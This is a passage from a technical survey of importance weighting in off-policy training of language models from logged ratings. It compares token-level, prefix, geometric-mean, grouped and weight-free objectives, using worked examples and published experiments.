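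VRPO needs no importance weights because both sets of pairs come from the same policy, so its variance does not grow exponentially with length, the problem that makes IPS impractical. But the logged replies must actually have come from the reference policy. Ye and colleagues also prove that, in large samples, VRPO has lower variance than the method it modifies only when the model being trained cannot represent people's preferences exactly.

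On a dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, with a GPT model as the judge, VRPO won 78–81% of comparisons against DPO, depending on the sampling temperature. It won 81–84% against a version of DPO with the same basic loss as VRPO but without its two extra terms, so the gain did not come from the choice of loss. On a separate set of general instructions, VRPO beat the fine-tuned starting model 93.8% of the time, compared with 84.1% for DPO.

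In a summarisation task where Ye and colleagues used a reference model that differed from the source of the logged replies, VRPO still beat DPO, but by less. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from lower variance. The auxiliary model was more flexible than the Bradley–Terry model and labelled new pairs, so VRPO may have learned preferences from it that the simpler model could not have learned from the human labels alone.

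## Can the weights be computed on something smaller than the whole text?

The variance of a whole-text weight can grow exponentially with the text's length because the weight is a product of one ratio per token. Most reinforcement-learning methods for language models avoid this product by giving each token its own weight. For logs of human feedback, researchers have also tried grouping texts and weighting each group.

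### One weight per token

PPO multiplies each token's advantage by that token's ratio ρt alone. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used variant, does without the separate model that PPO needs to estimate advantages. It generates several replies to the same prompt and gives every token in a reply the same advantage:

(reward of the reply − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

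Without clipping, and with plain ratings instead of advantages, each term of the objective is ρt × r. Its average over the log is the value of a hybrid policy in which the new model picks token t and the old system picks all the others. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (Han and Hu, 2026) shows that token-level weights give an unbiased gradient for PPO's surrogate objective, but not for the new model's value.

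In the earlier two-token example, the surrogate stayed at 0.5 while the true value fell to 0.18. The same error can cause training to produce the wrong model. Suppose the old system picks two tokens independently, each being a with probability 0.9 and b with probability 0.1. Readers rate aa 0.5, ab and ba 0.4, and bb 1.

| First token | Average rating if the old system picks the second token | Highest possible rating |
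|---|---|---|
| a | 0.49 | 0.5 |
| b | 0.46 | 1 |

Token-level training uses the middle column to score the first token, so the model learns to start with a, even with an infinitely long log. The trained model always writes aa, which has a value of 0.5. Training with whole-text weights leads to bb, which has a value of 1.

New replies can correct this mistake. Token-level training does teach the model to write b after b. Once the model does so more than one time in six, replies that start with b score higher on average than replies that start with a, and new samples show this. With a fixed log, training still values the first b by what the old system wrote next.

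For small enough updates, raising the surrogate makes the model better than the policy that generated the replies. Han and Hu point out that it doesn't necessarily make the model better than it was before the update. With a fixed log, the replies always come from the original logging policy, so a guarantee of improving on that policy becomes less useful as training goes on.

*VESPO* describes the same error as an approximation. If all the ratios are close to 1, their product is roughly

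w ≈ 1 + (ρ1 − 1) + (ρ2 − 1) + … + (ρT − 1)

In the exact gradient, this whole sum multiplies the gradient of every token. Token-level weights keep only the token's own term, so in a 1,000-token reply they drop 999 of the 1,000 corrections for each token. The approximation is reasonable for short texts and for models that have hardly changed.

The problem may not be visible in the ratios. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (2026) constructs a case in which both models always write h after the first token c, so the ratio for h is exactly 1. The new model may have almost stopped writing c, but a token-level method still trains on the h that follows it at full weight. Some researchers assume that token-level weighting is unbiased. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), for example, make this a premise of a theorem in *Distribution-Centric Policy Optimization Dominates Exploration-Exploitation Trade-off*.

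Clipping adds another bias. Han and Hu prove that when token-level ratios are clipped, subtracting the group's average reward is generally not enough to stop the gradient from depending on irrelevant differences between replies. Score centering corrects this by subtracting the average weighted gradient at each position, which requires only a sum over the vocabulary. Subtracting the group average is enough when the weights are computed on the whole text.

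### Prefix weights

A prefix weight is the product of the ratios up to the current token t, ρ1 × … × ρt. It corrects for the tokens up to t but not for later ones.

*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* proves that this lowers the variance. Write the whole-text weight as w = pt × ε, where pt is the prefix weight and ε is the product of the later ratios. Whatever the first t tokens are, ε averages 1 over the old system's continuations. The variance therefore splits into two parts:

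Var(w) = Var(pt) + E[pt² × Var(ε | first t tokens)]

The last term is positive whenever the two models differ on later tokens that the old system can reach. In the earlier example with a χ² of 0.05 per token, the mean squared weight is about 17,000 for a text of 200 tokens, about 130 for the prefix that ends at token 100, and 1.6 for the prefix that ends at token 10. But the last token's prefix is the whole text, so prefix weights do not stop the exponential growth.

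The same paper proves that prefix weights give an unbiased gradient of the true value if they multiply the current model's advantages. Each advantage depends only on the text so far and on how the current model would continue it, so the tokens that actually came next don't affect it. *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* (2026) derives the same correction from the policy gradient theorem.

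A log of ratings does not contain these advantages. It has one rating per text, so the rating used for any token also depends on the rest of the text, which the old system wrote. Cumulative token policy optimization (CTPO), the method that *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* tests, also gives every token the reward of the whole reply, so the proof does not cover it directly. With plain ratings and no clipping, the term for token t in CTPO's objective is the value of another hybrid, in which the new model writes the first t tokens and the old system writes the rest. In the two-token example, a model that always picks b scores (0.46 + 1)/2 = 0.73, and one that always picks a scores 0.495. The objective ranks the better model higher but underestimates the difference between them.

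### The geometric mean

*Group Sequence Policy Optimization* (2025) introduced a method of the same name (GSPO), which gives the whole reply a single weight but takes its T-th root:

w^(1/T) = (ρ1 × … × ρT)^(1/T)

This is the geometric mean of the token-level ratios. According to the paper, without the root, a few tokens can make the weight fluctuate dramatically, and replies of different lengths would need different clipping limits. *Geometric-Mean Policy Optimization* (2025) reports the same problem in GRPO training runs, where the unnormalised products became very large as replies got longer.

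Taking the T-th root of the weight w, where T is the number of tokens in the reply, solves the numerical problem by removing most of the correction. *VESPO* shows that weighting by w^(1/T) amounts to averaging over texts drawn in proportion to π0^(1−1/T) × π^(1/T). This distribution is the new model π for a one-token reply and approaches the logging policy π0 as T grows.

GSPO also gives the same weight to texts whose true weights are very different. If the geometric mean of the ratios is 1.01 in both a 200-token reply and a 2,000-token reply, GSPO gives both a weight of 1.01, though their true weights are 7.3 and about 440 million. *ReSPO* (2026) repeats this derivation and, like VESPO, replaces the root with a fixed function of the whole-text weight.

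A fixed clipping limit on the geometric mean corresponds to different whole-text weights at different lengths. In the *VESPO* experiments, GSPO limited the geometric mean to between 0.9997 and 1.0004. The upper limit corresponds to a whole-text weight of 1.04 for a 100-token reply and about 55 for a 10,000-token reply.

The table shows what each objective would average in the two-token example, without clipping.

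| Model | True value | Whole-text weights | Token-level weights | Prefix weights | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks a | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.495 | 0.45 |
| Always picks b | 1 | 1 | 0.46 | 0.73 | 0.10 |

On a fixed log of long texts, the geometric mean has almost the same effect as imitation. The gradient for each text is w^(1/T) × r × ∇log π(y)/T. Because w^(1/T) stays close to 1, this is nearly the gradient of rating-weighted imitation divided by the text's length. If the three replies A, B and C all had 100 tokens, the model that maximises this objective would have a value of 0.55, the same as with imitation and well below the 0.9 of a model that always writes C. GSPO, however, uses advantages, which are negative for below-average replies, so it also trains the model to avoid them.

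### VESPO's weighting

VESPO (variational sequence-level soft policy optimization) keeps the whole-text weight w and passes it through a function φ. Using φ(w) in place of w amounts to averaging over texts from some other distribution Q, proportional to π0 × φ(w). *VESPO* therefore chooses Q first and works out φ from it. Q should stay close to the logging policy but lean towards texts that the new model prefers, so it minimises

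KL(Q from π0) − α × E[log w], with the average over texts from Q

subject to a limit on the average of w under Q, which controls the variance. Setting the derivative to zero gives Q proportional to π0 × w^α × e^(−λw), where λ comes from the limit. The method uses a rescaled version that equals 1 when w = 1:

φ(w) = w^c1 × e^(c2 × (1 − w))

For replies with above-average rewards, c1 = 2 and c2 = 3. For the others, c1 = 3 and c2 = 2, which reduces the penalty on bad replies that the model has already become less likely to write. No reply can get a weight above about 1.24.

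Unlike a cap, the function φ shrinks large weights almost to zero. For a good reply, φ is 0.20 at w = 2 and less than 10^−12 at w = 12, the weight of reply C in the three-reply example. This does little harm in reinforcement learning, since new replies soon arrive with weights near 1. On a fixed log, training would nearly stop once the model had moved about 1 nat, because a typical reply from the new model would then have a weight of about 2.7, which φ reduces to 0.04.

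### Results with fresh replies and automatic rewards

*VESPO* trained models on maths problems and used a program to check the answers. It made the replies out of date by splitting each batch across N successive updates before generating new ones. The table gives the average accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on four maths benchmarks. SAPO is soft adaptive policy optimization, a token-level method that replaces clipping with a smooth limit.

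| Updates per batch of replies | GRPO | GSPO | SAPO | VESPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 54.0% | 59.9% | 65.2% | 70.0% |
| 8 | 57.0% | 59.1% | 51.7% | 70.0% |
| 16 | 51.1% | 58.3% | 50.5% | 67.3% |
| 32 | 52.4% | 50.0% | 20.9% | 64.5% |
| 64 | 48.6% | 47.6% | 16.5% | 61.8% |

VESPO's advantage was much smaller with other models. At eight updates per batch, it tied with SAPO at 60.9% on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and scored 28.3%, against 26.8% for GRPO, on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. On programming problems, where the reward came from running the code, it scored 63.0%, against 61.8% for SAPO. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the highest average score on the test benchmarks, which biases all the figures somewhat upward.

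The paper also tests VESPO with length normalisation. Dividing log w by T made training collapse after about 350 updates, and dividing by √T caused repeated spikes in the gradient. The paper attributes both failures to the length bias, in which long replies dominate the updates and encourage even longer ones. But normalised weights all lie close to 1, where φ suppresses almost nothing, so the collapse may instead show that training needs some limit on out-of-date replies.

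*Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* compared CTPO with GRPO and GSPO on competition maths. The models could write and run Python code, and their replies could be up to 8,000 tokens long.

| Model | Before training | GRPO | GSPO | CTPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 3.9% | 43.2% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 6.1% | 54.6% | 55.5% | 58.8% |

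CTPO had the best average for both models, although with the larger model GRPO scored highest on one of the four competitions and GSPO on another. Much of the gain came from how CTPO clips its weights. The logarithm of a prefix weight is a sum over tokens, so its typical size grows with the square root of the position. CTPO widens its limits on the logarithm at the same rate, which lets the weight range from 0.78 to 1.65 at token 100 and from 0.14 to 55 at token 6,400. With fixed limits of 0.5 and 5, the larger model's average fell to 55.7%, about the same as GSPO's. The fixed limits affected up to 20% of late tokens and almost no early ones.

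None of these experiments used human ratings, and *VESPO* lists preference-based rewards as untested. The mathematical results also hold for a fixed log: token-level weights estimate the surrogate, prefix weights vary less than whole-text weights, and the geometric mean corrects long texts less than short ones. The accuracy figures are much weaker evidence about a fixed log, because it is a single batch, while even at 64 updates per batch the model received new replies about 23 times over its 1,500 updates. All the methods in the first table also did worse at 64 updates per batch than at four.

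GRPO, GSPO, VESPO and CTPO all compare each reply with others to the same prompt, but a log of user ratings usually has only one reply per prompt. A developer applying these methods to such a log would need another baseline, such as a reward model's prediction.

### Weighting groups of texts

Different texts can be nearly the same to a reader. Saito and Joachims (2022), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Large Action Spaces via Embeddings*, use this to reduce the variance for recommender systems that choose among thousands or millions of items. They describe each item by features, such as a film's genre, and compute the weight from the features:

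w(e) = π(e)/π0(e)

Here π(e) is the probability that the new policy picks any item with features e, and π0(e) is the same probability for the logging policy. This weight is the average of the ordinary weights over logged items with these features. Replacing individual weights with their group average removes the variation within each group. Leaving out later tokens lowers the variance of a prefix weight for the same reason, because a prefix weight is a group weight where the group is all the texts that begin the same way.

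Overlap becomes easier to satisfy, because the old system need only have produced something from each group that the new policy uses. In return, the estimate assumes that the average rating within a group is the same under both policies. The bias is

Σ π(e) × [r0(e) − r1(e)], summed over the groups

where r0(e) is a group's average rating when the old system picks the items and r1(e) is its average when the new policy does. The bias vanishes if all items with the same features have the same rating.

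Suppose a developer groups replies B and C from the three-reply example. The old system writes one of them with probability 0.2 and the new model with probability 0.8, so both get a weight of 4 instead of 1.33 for B and 12 for C. The variance of a single entry falls from 5.36 to 1.11, but the average estimate is 0.64 instead of 0.76. The estimate is too low because the old system mostly wrote B from this group, while the new model mostly writes C, which readers prefer. Grouping is more accurate than plain IPS for logs of fewer than 295 ratings. Clipping at 5 is more accurate than plain IPS only for logs of fewer than about 45.

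The grouped objective does not distinguish between B and C during training. It is highest for any model that never writes A, and such a model's true value could be anywhere from 0.6 to 0.9.

### Sets of replies

Bhargava and colleagues can weight a ranked list by the set of replies in it if the order of the replies does not affect people's preferences. The model builds a list of K replies by drawing the first with probability π(a), then drawing each later one from those that remain, with their probabilities rescaled.

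The value, here the probability that the model's first reply is also the person's favourite, is

V = Σ ν(S) × E[q(a* | S)], summed over all sets S of K replies

where ν(S) is the probability that the model's list consists of the replies in S, a* is the person's favourite, and q(a | S) is the probability that the model puts a first when its list consists of S. Multiplying and dividing by the logging policy's ν0(S), as in ordinary IPS, gives the set estimate:

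(1/n) × Σ [ν(Si)/ν0(Si)] × q(ai* | Si)

The variance is lower because there are fewer sets than lists (seven replies have 5,040 orderings but form only one set) and because q replaces the yes-or-no outcome of whether the first reply was the favourite. With the three replies and lists of two, the list C, B has a weight of 38 and the list B, C has a weight of 17. The set estimate gives both a weight of 27.

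The published formula contains a small error, however. Bhargava and colleagues compute q(a | S) as π(a) divided by the total probability of the replies in S, which is exact only when the list contains every candidate. For the set of B and C, their formula gives a probability of 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 that the new model puts C first. Drawing the list as described gives C, B with probability 0.30 and B, C with probability 0.15, so the correct figure is 0.30/0.45 ≈ 0.67. Summing the probabilities of all the lists that start with a, then dividing by ν(S), avoids the bias.

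Their simulations used seven candidate replies and 3,000 logged lists. When the lists contained all seven, plain IPS had the largest error, while the set estimate did well because all its weights were 1. A doubly robust version with set weights had the smallest error when the reward model had the right form. When the reward model had the wrong form and lists had more than four replies, estimates from the reward model alone were the least accurate, and the set estimate was second best.

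They then took 500 prompts from Nectar, a dataset with seven replies per prompt from well-known language models. Microsoft's Phi-3 served as the logging policy, and the target policies were mixtures of Phi-3 and Llama 3. The set estimate had the smallest error for lists of more than two replies, and plain IPS had the largest error at every length. For lists of two, the reward model alone worked well because people were almost equally likely to prefer either of the best two replies, so a constant prediction of 0.5 was nearly right.

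In this test, the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the seven existing replies, so the models only chose among those replies and did not write their own. This keeps the weights manageable but evaluates a different policy from the one that generates text freely. The method also requires ranked lists, so it does not apply to a log with one rated reply per prompt.

### Neighbourhoods of similar sentences

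Kiyohara and colleagues group sentences by similarity, without fixed boundaries between groups. Their policy picks a prompt, and a frozen language model writes a sentence from it. With 1,000 possible prompts, weighting by the probability of the prompt gives high variance and does not use the fact that many prompts lead to nearly the same sentence.

Their method, Direct Sentence Off-policy gradient (DSO), uses a kernel K(s, s′), a function that is large when two sentences are similar. A Gaussian kernel is largest for identical sentences and falls smoothly with the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning. The probability of the neighbourhood of sentence s is

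π(near s) = Σ K(s, s′) × π(s′), summed over all sentences s′

and the importance weight is π(near s)/π0(near s). The overlap condition is correspondingly weaker. The old system must have had some chance of producing a sentence similar to each one the new policy can produce, but not the same sentence.

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, but training does not require it. For each logged sentence si with rating ri, the gradient is

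ri × E[K(si, s′) × ∇log π(a)] / π0(near si)

where a is a prompt drawn from the current policy and s′ is a new sentence that the frozen model writes from it. The current policy becomes more likely to pick prompts that lead to sentences like the well-rated ones in the log. Only the denominator has to be estimated, and since it doesn't depend on the current policy, this can happen once, before training starts.

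As with any grouping, the main source of bias is that the two policies may produce different sentences within a neighbourhood, and readers may rate these differently. For example, a recommendation and a warning about the same film may have similar embeddings. Two smaller bias terms arise because the gradient uses neighbourhoods instead of exact sentences. Narrowing the bandwidth, which sets how far a neighbourhood extends, reduces all three biases but increases the variance.

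In simulations with 1,000 possible actions, DSO with 500 log entries outperformed plain IPS, a reward model, a doubly robust method and a method with fixed clusters, each with 8,000 entries. The competing methods performed much worse when there were 500 or more actions or when rewards were noisy.

A more realistic test used film descriptions. The policy chose one of 1,000 keywords, and the language model Mistral-7B used that keyword to write a description of a film. A model trained on ratings from the MovieLens website simulated the user's response. The log had 50,000 entries. Averaged over 25 runs, DSO improved on descriptions written without a keyword by about five times as much as the other methods did.

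Part of DSO's stability may come from an unintended limit on the weights. DSO worked best when a second model, trained with squared error, predicted the denominator. Squared error hardly penalises a prediction of 10^−4 when the true value is 10^−5, but this mistake makes the weight ten times smaller. Estimating the denominator by sampling instead gave high variance with a narrow bandwidth and noticeable bias with a wide one, so the bandwidth needed careful tuning.

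The same formula could in principle train the language model itself, with s′ drawn directly from the model. Each new text would get credit according to its similarity to the logged text for the same prompt. This might work for one-sentence film descriptions, but two long replies to an open-ended question may have little in common. The neighbourhoods would therefore have to be wide, which makes them likely to contain both good and bad replies.

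## Can the weights be left out?

Training without the importance weights is a more drastic remedy than shrinking them. Imitation weighted by ratings omits them. It barely improved on the logging policy in the three-reply example, but it has a mathematical justification because it maximises a lower bound on the value.

### A lower bound without weights

Every positive number w satisfies w ≥ 1 + log w, and the two sides are equal only at w = 1. If ratings are never negative, multiplying both sides by the rating and averaging over the log gives

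V(π) = E0[w × r] ≥ E0[r × (1 + log w)]

where E0 is the average over texts from the logging policy. Because log w = log π(y) − log π0(y), the right-hand side is E0[r × log π(y)] plus a constant that does not depend on the new model. Maximising the bound is therefore supervised fine-tuning with each text weighted by its rating, and it doesn't require the propensities.

Robotics researchers were using this inequality by 2008. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, apply it to language models trained on selected good texts. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, apply it to conversations, each with a score. The proof in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) assumes overlap, but if the ratings are non-negative, the bound holds without it, because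 texts missing from the log can only add to the true value.

The bound is much less noisy than the IPS estimate because log w is a sum over tokens, while w is a product. In the earlier example of 200 tokens with a favoured probability of 0.612, the standard deviation is about 130 for the weights and 3.2 for their logarithms. But the bound can be very loose. If every text has a rating of 1, the true value is 1 for any model, but the bound for the model in the example is about −4.

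The three-reply example shows the same problem:

| Policy | Probabilities of A, B, C | True value | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging policy | 0.80, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.535 | 0.535 |
| Policy with the highest bound | 0.75, 0.17, 0.08 | 0.550 | 0.542 |
| Target policy | 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| Always C | 0, 0, 1 | 0.90 | −∞ |

The bound is tight only at the logging policy. Its gradient there equals that of the true value, so training starts in the right direction. Any policy with a bound above 0.535 is also certain to be better than the logging policy. But the bound falls so quickly as the model moves away that its maximum is close to where training started.

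How much the model improves depends on how much the texts differ. The policy with the highest bound has probabilities proportional to π0 × r, and substituting these into the definition of the value gives

value after training = V(π0) + (variance of r(y) between logged texts) / V(π0)

In the example, the gain is 0.0083/0.535, or about 0.015. Maths problems with an automatic checker are the most favourable case for leaving the weights out. Every solution is rated 0 or 1, so the variance is V(π0) × (1 − V(π0)) and the value after training is exactly 1, the maximum. With a long log, importance weights therefore cannot improve on copying the correct solutions. Thumbs-up data are different because most texts please some readers and not others, and only the differences between texts' average ratings contribute to the gain.

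Leaving out the weights does not prevent propensity overfitting either. With one logged reply per prompt and positive ratings, the model still maximises the objective by repeating every logged reply.

### Repeated rounds

A developer can collect new replies and ratings from the trained model and train again. If each round fits the data fully, it multiplies every reply's probability by its rating and rescales, so after k rounds the probabilities are proportional to π0 × r^k. In the example, the value is 0.70 after five rounds and 0.87 after ten.

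When all readers agree, weighting each text in a single log by the tenth power of its rating gives the same result as ten rounds, provided the log has enough Cs. This doesn't work with thumbs-up data, because raising 0 or 1 to the tenth power leaves it unchanged.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data*, study the case where the rounds are too short to fit the data fully. Their algorithm takes S gradient steps on replies from one version of the model before drawing new ones. It is ordinary REINFORCE when S = 1. They prove that it converges to the best action for any fixed S if all average ratings are positive, one action is better than all the others, and the learning rate times the highest rating is below 4. The distance from the best value eventually shrinks in proportion to 1/T, where T is the total number of gradient steps.

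Older data can even speed up learning. Suppose there are K actions and the best one starts with a small probability x. REINFORCE then needs at least on the order of x^−(K−1) steps, whereas training with a suitable S needs only about (1/x) × log(1/x). With three actions and x = 0.01, that is 10,000 steps compared with 460, ignoring constants. REINFORCE is slow because a rare action has a tiny gradient, so the second-best action comes to dominate first, which makes the best one rarer still. With a fixed set of replies, training continues towards π0 × r, where the best action is more likely relative to every other action than it was under π0. In simulations with up to 100 actions, REINFORCE stalled for a long time at the second-best action, while training with new data every 512 steps made steady progress.

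The theory assumes that each batch is infinitely large, so a rare action is never missing from it. It also covers only a choice among separate actions. Convergence requires an unlimited number of rounds, but a fixed log provides only one. After that round, the model in the example has a value of 0.55.

### Ratings below zero

The weight w is always at least 1 + log w. Multiplying both sides by a text's negative rating r reverses the inequality, so r × (1 + log w) is an upper bound on the text's true contribution, w × r. As the model becomes less likely to write the text, w approaches zero and the true contribution rises to zero, but the bound rises without limit. Training can therefore keep raising the objective by making one bad text less and less likely.

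Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters on its own solutions to grade-school maths problems, rated 1 if right and −1 if wrong. Without importance weights, accuracy improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of the output had no recognisable answer. According to *ASymPO* (2026), leaving out the logging policy as a common reference can also make good and bad replies affect the loss on very different scales, even if their advantages add up to zero.

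Negative ratings are still useful. Subtracting the average of 0.535 from the ratings of the three replies leaves −0.035, 0.065 and 0.365. In the model with one adjustable score per reply, the gradient for each score is then the reply's propensity times its centred rating, whatever the model's current probabilities. C's score rises fastest, so the model ends up always writing C, the best reply. This is partly luck, because if C made up 2% of the log and A 83%, B's score would rise fastest and the model would end up always writing B.

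Le Roux and colleagues prove that, without importance weights, subtracting a baseline c from the ratings adds −c × KL(π0 from π) to the loss. A positive baseline therefore pushes the model away from the log, and a negative one pulls it closer. In the example, a baseline of −1, which adds 1 to every rating, lowers the value after training from 0.550 to 0.540.

AsymRE, a method from Meta, sets the baseline somewhat below the average rating. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) shows that this amounts to REINFORCE plus a term for imitating the older model's replies. According to *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026), shifting the baseline suitably also acts as pessimism when the objective includes a KL penalty.

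### Evidence from conversations

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both plain and centred ratings. A simulated user posed each question to Llama 3.1 8B, encouraged it to think harder and then asked for a final answer. GPT-4o scored the conversations from 0 to 10. ReFit weights each conversation by its score, while SWiFt first subtracts the average score for the same question and divides by the standard deviation. The researchers prove only that the error of SWiFt's objective is limited by a quantity that grows with the largest weight, so SWiFt has no proper lower bound.

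The table gives the results when the model had to write out its reasoning. "Score" is GPT-4o's overall score, which training was meant to raise.

| Dataset | Accuracy, untrained | Accuracy, ReFit | Accuracy, SWiFt | Score, untrained | Score, ReFit | Score, SWiFt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC | 37.7% | 78.9% | 79.9% | 6.47 | 7.12 | 7.19 |
| SciQA | 49.6% | 91.6% | 92.5% | 7.00 | 7.64 | 7.61 |
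| OpenBookQA | 36.3% | 65.0% | 68.1% | 5.99 | 5.84 | 6.16 |
| MMLU | 27.7% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 5.87 | 5.59 | 5.59 |
| CoSQL | 20.0% | 65.0% | 65.0% | 5.65 | 4.91 | 4.87 |
| MathDial | 0.0% | 8.7% | 19.3% | 2.01 | 2.38 | 1.88 |

Accuracy rose on every test, often by a lot. SWiFt was the most accurate method on seven of twelve tests, counting these and six more without written reasoning, ahead of versions of DPO and of fine-tuning on only the best conversations. But the score that training was supposed to maximise fell on MMLU and CoSQL with both methods, and the drop on CoSQL was well outside the margin of error. GPT-4o already rated the untrained model's ARC answers 7.3 out of 10 for correctness, so some of the gain in accuracy may come from stating answers in the expected form. The experiments don't include an importance-weighted method, so they don't show how much leaving out the weights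 hurt performance.

### Putting some of the weights back

Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by making it touch the true value somewhere other than the logging policy. For any positive number a,

w ≥ a × (1 + log(w/a))

with equality at w = a. The gradient of the right-hand side is a × ∇log π(y), so a takes the place of the importance weight in training. With a = 1 this is the original bound. Importance-weighted supervised fine-tuning (iw-SFT) instead uses a = q(y)/π0(y), where q is a recent copy of the model. If q is the current model, the gradient is the same as the IPS gradient, and so is its variance. Qin and Springenberg therefore let q lag behind and clip or smooth the ratio. Any positive a still gives a valid lower bound, so this makes the bound looser without making it wrong.

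The iw-SFT paper illustrates the method with two actions, one that always succeeds and one that succeeds half the time. The logging policy picks each equally often, and the developer keeps only the successes. Two thirds of these come from the better action, so ordinary fine-tuning picks it two thirds of the time and succeeds with probability 5/6. With iw-SFT, the model learns to pick the better action every time. The additional information comes from the propensities. Since the logging policy picked both actions equally often, twice as many successes means twice the success rate. Each update of q has the same effect as another round of training, but needs no new ratings.

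For language models, the researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on 1,000 carefully selected solutions written by a Gemini model. The resulting model scored 66.7% on the 2024 AIME, a maths competition, while an earlier paper reported 56.7% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, a difference of three problems out of 30. The scores were 64.1% against 60.6% on graduate-level science questions, and 94.8% against 94.4% on MATH500.

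This is weak evidence for importance weighting. Gemini's probabilities were not available, so the starting model took the place of the logging policy. The ratio therefore measures how much more likely training has made a solution, not how over-represented it was in the data. All 1,000 solutions were also treated as equally good. In *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025), iw-SFT behaved much like the paper's own method during training but ended up less accurate.

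The tests with simulated robots are closer to a rated log, because each run had a score and the researchers estimated the logging policy from all the data. On three tasks with mixed-quality data, adding the weights to score-weighted fine-tuning raised performance from 39.3 to 40.9, from 84.9 to 85.0 and from 66.2 to 75.8. With expert data, the weights made almost no difference.

### Different weights for good and bad texts

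Tapered off-policy REINFORCE (TOPR), the method of Le Roux and colleagues, leaves out the importance weights only for texts with positive ratings, where this is safe. These texts get a weight of 1, as in supervised fine-tuning, while texts with negative ratings keep their importance weights, capped at 1.

The capped weight solves the problem with negative ratings. As the model stops writing a bad text, the weight goes to zero and the text stops affecting training. Good texts keep their full influence even if the model is very unlikely to write them, whereas they would contribute almost nothing to the IPS gradient. No weight exceeds 1, so the variance stays low. In the three-reply example with centred ratings, TOPR gives A zero probability and divides the probability between B and C in proportion to propensity times centred rating, which gives about 0.35 and 0.65. The value is 0.80, compared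 with 0.55 for plain reward-weighted fine-tuning.

In the grade-school maths experiment, the researchers generated 16 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems and trained on them for one pass. TOPR kept improving, while the unweighted method collapsed. PPO stopped making progress because most solutions soon left its clipping range, and DPO did better than PPO but worse than TOPR. Training on only the correct solutions was stable but clearly less accurate than TOPR, so the incorrect solutions contained useful information.

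Full importance weights did as well as TOPR in the standard setup, which is surprising given their variance. But the gradients grew larger as training went on, and a limit on gradient size was restricting them. When this limit was relaxed a hundredfold and 60% of the solutions in the data were wrong, full importance weighting made the model worse than before training, while TOPR still improved it. By the end of training with full weights, 31% of the model's solutions were malformed, compared with 12% for the original model.

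TOPR's accuracy also depended on the baseline, and was highest when right solutions had 10–20% of the total influence. With equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, this requires a baseline of 0.6 to 0.8, far above the average rating of 0. AsymRE sets the baseline below the average rating, probably because it has no importance ratio to stop bad texts from dominating.

### Experiments that remove the ratio

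*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares training with and without weights in a setting where the propensities are known exactly. Llama 3.1 8B answers a question, a much larger model writes a critique, and Llama revises its answer. Training then teaches Llama to give the revised answer straight away. The logging policy is Llama with the critique in its prompt, and the target policy is Llama without the critique.

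The researchers compared full weights, clipped weights and no weights on logic puzzles and competition maths. Training without weights was consistently more stable and produced a more accurate final model. They conclude that variance matters more than bias here. Their weights were token-level ratios, so even the milder form of weighting made the results worse. A baseline was still important. Copying only the correct revisions, which is reward-weighted fine-tuning with ratings of 0 and 1, did worse than the unweighted method with a baseline.

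Zhang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?*, separate two functions of the ratio in PPO and GRPO. It multiplies each token's gradient, which corrects for older data, and it determines which tokens clipping leaves out. They removed one function at a time while training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. They used each batch of replies for two updates.

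GRPO trained almost as well without the importance-weight correction but became unstable without clipping. Removing the correction was also harmless in two other variants, DAPO and GSPO. In Dr. GRPO, which does not divide advantages by their standard deviation, the final reward was 0.74 with both the correction and clipping, 0.71 without the correction and 0.73 without clipping. Training with neither an importance ratio nor clipping collapsed after 120–180 steps unless the researchers added a strong KL penalty.

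GRPO also collapsed with one update per batch, when every ratio is exactly 1 and there is nothing to correct. Clipping never takes effect in this case, so the collapse suggests that the updates lacked a limit. Zhang and colleagues add one in likelihood-gated policy optimization (LGPO), which uses no ratio. LGPO skips replies whose tokens have a geometric mean probability above about 0.86, because small changes to probabilities near 1 cause large changes in KL divergence. Skipping the same share of replies at random led to collapse within 100 steps.

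LGPO matched GRPO on maths benchmarks, averaging 26.0% against 25.5% for one model and 34.0% against 33.0% for another. LGPO took 2.85 hours for one pass through the data, compared with 3.37 for GRPO. On Countdown, with 16 updates per batch, LGPO reached a final reward of 0.76 and GRPO reached 0.66.

### When leaving out the weights should fail

Zhang and colleagues derive the bias in the gradient from dropping the correction. For a single token it is

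E0[(1 − ρ) × A × ∇log π]

where ρ is the token's ratio and A its advantage. The bias is zero when the model equals the logging policy and grows as they move apart. Zhang and colleagues expect LGPO to get worse with enough updates per batch, and recommend methods with a KL penalty for data that are much older. They tested only models of up to 3 billion parameters, on tasks with automatic checks.

In both direct tests, the model kept producing new replies, so the importance ratios had little to correct. With a fixed log, the bias from leaving out the weights keeps growing, and eventually the unweighted gradient pulls the three-reply model back towards A.

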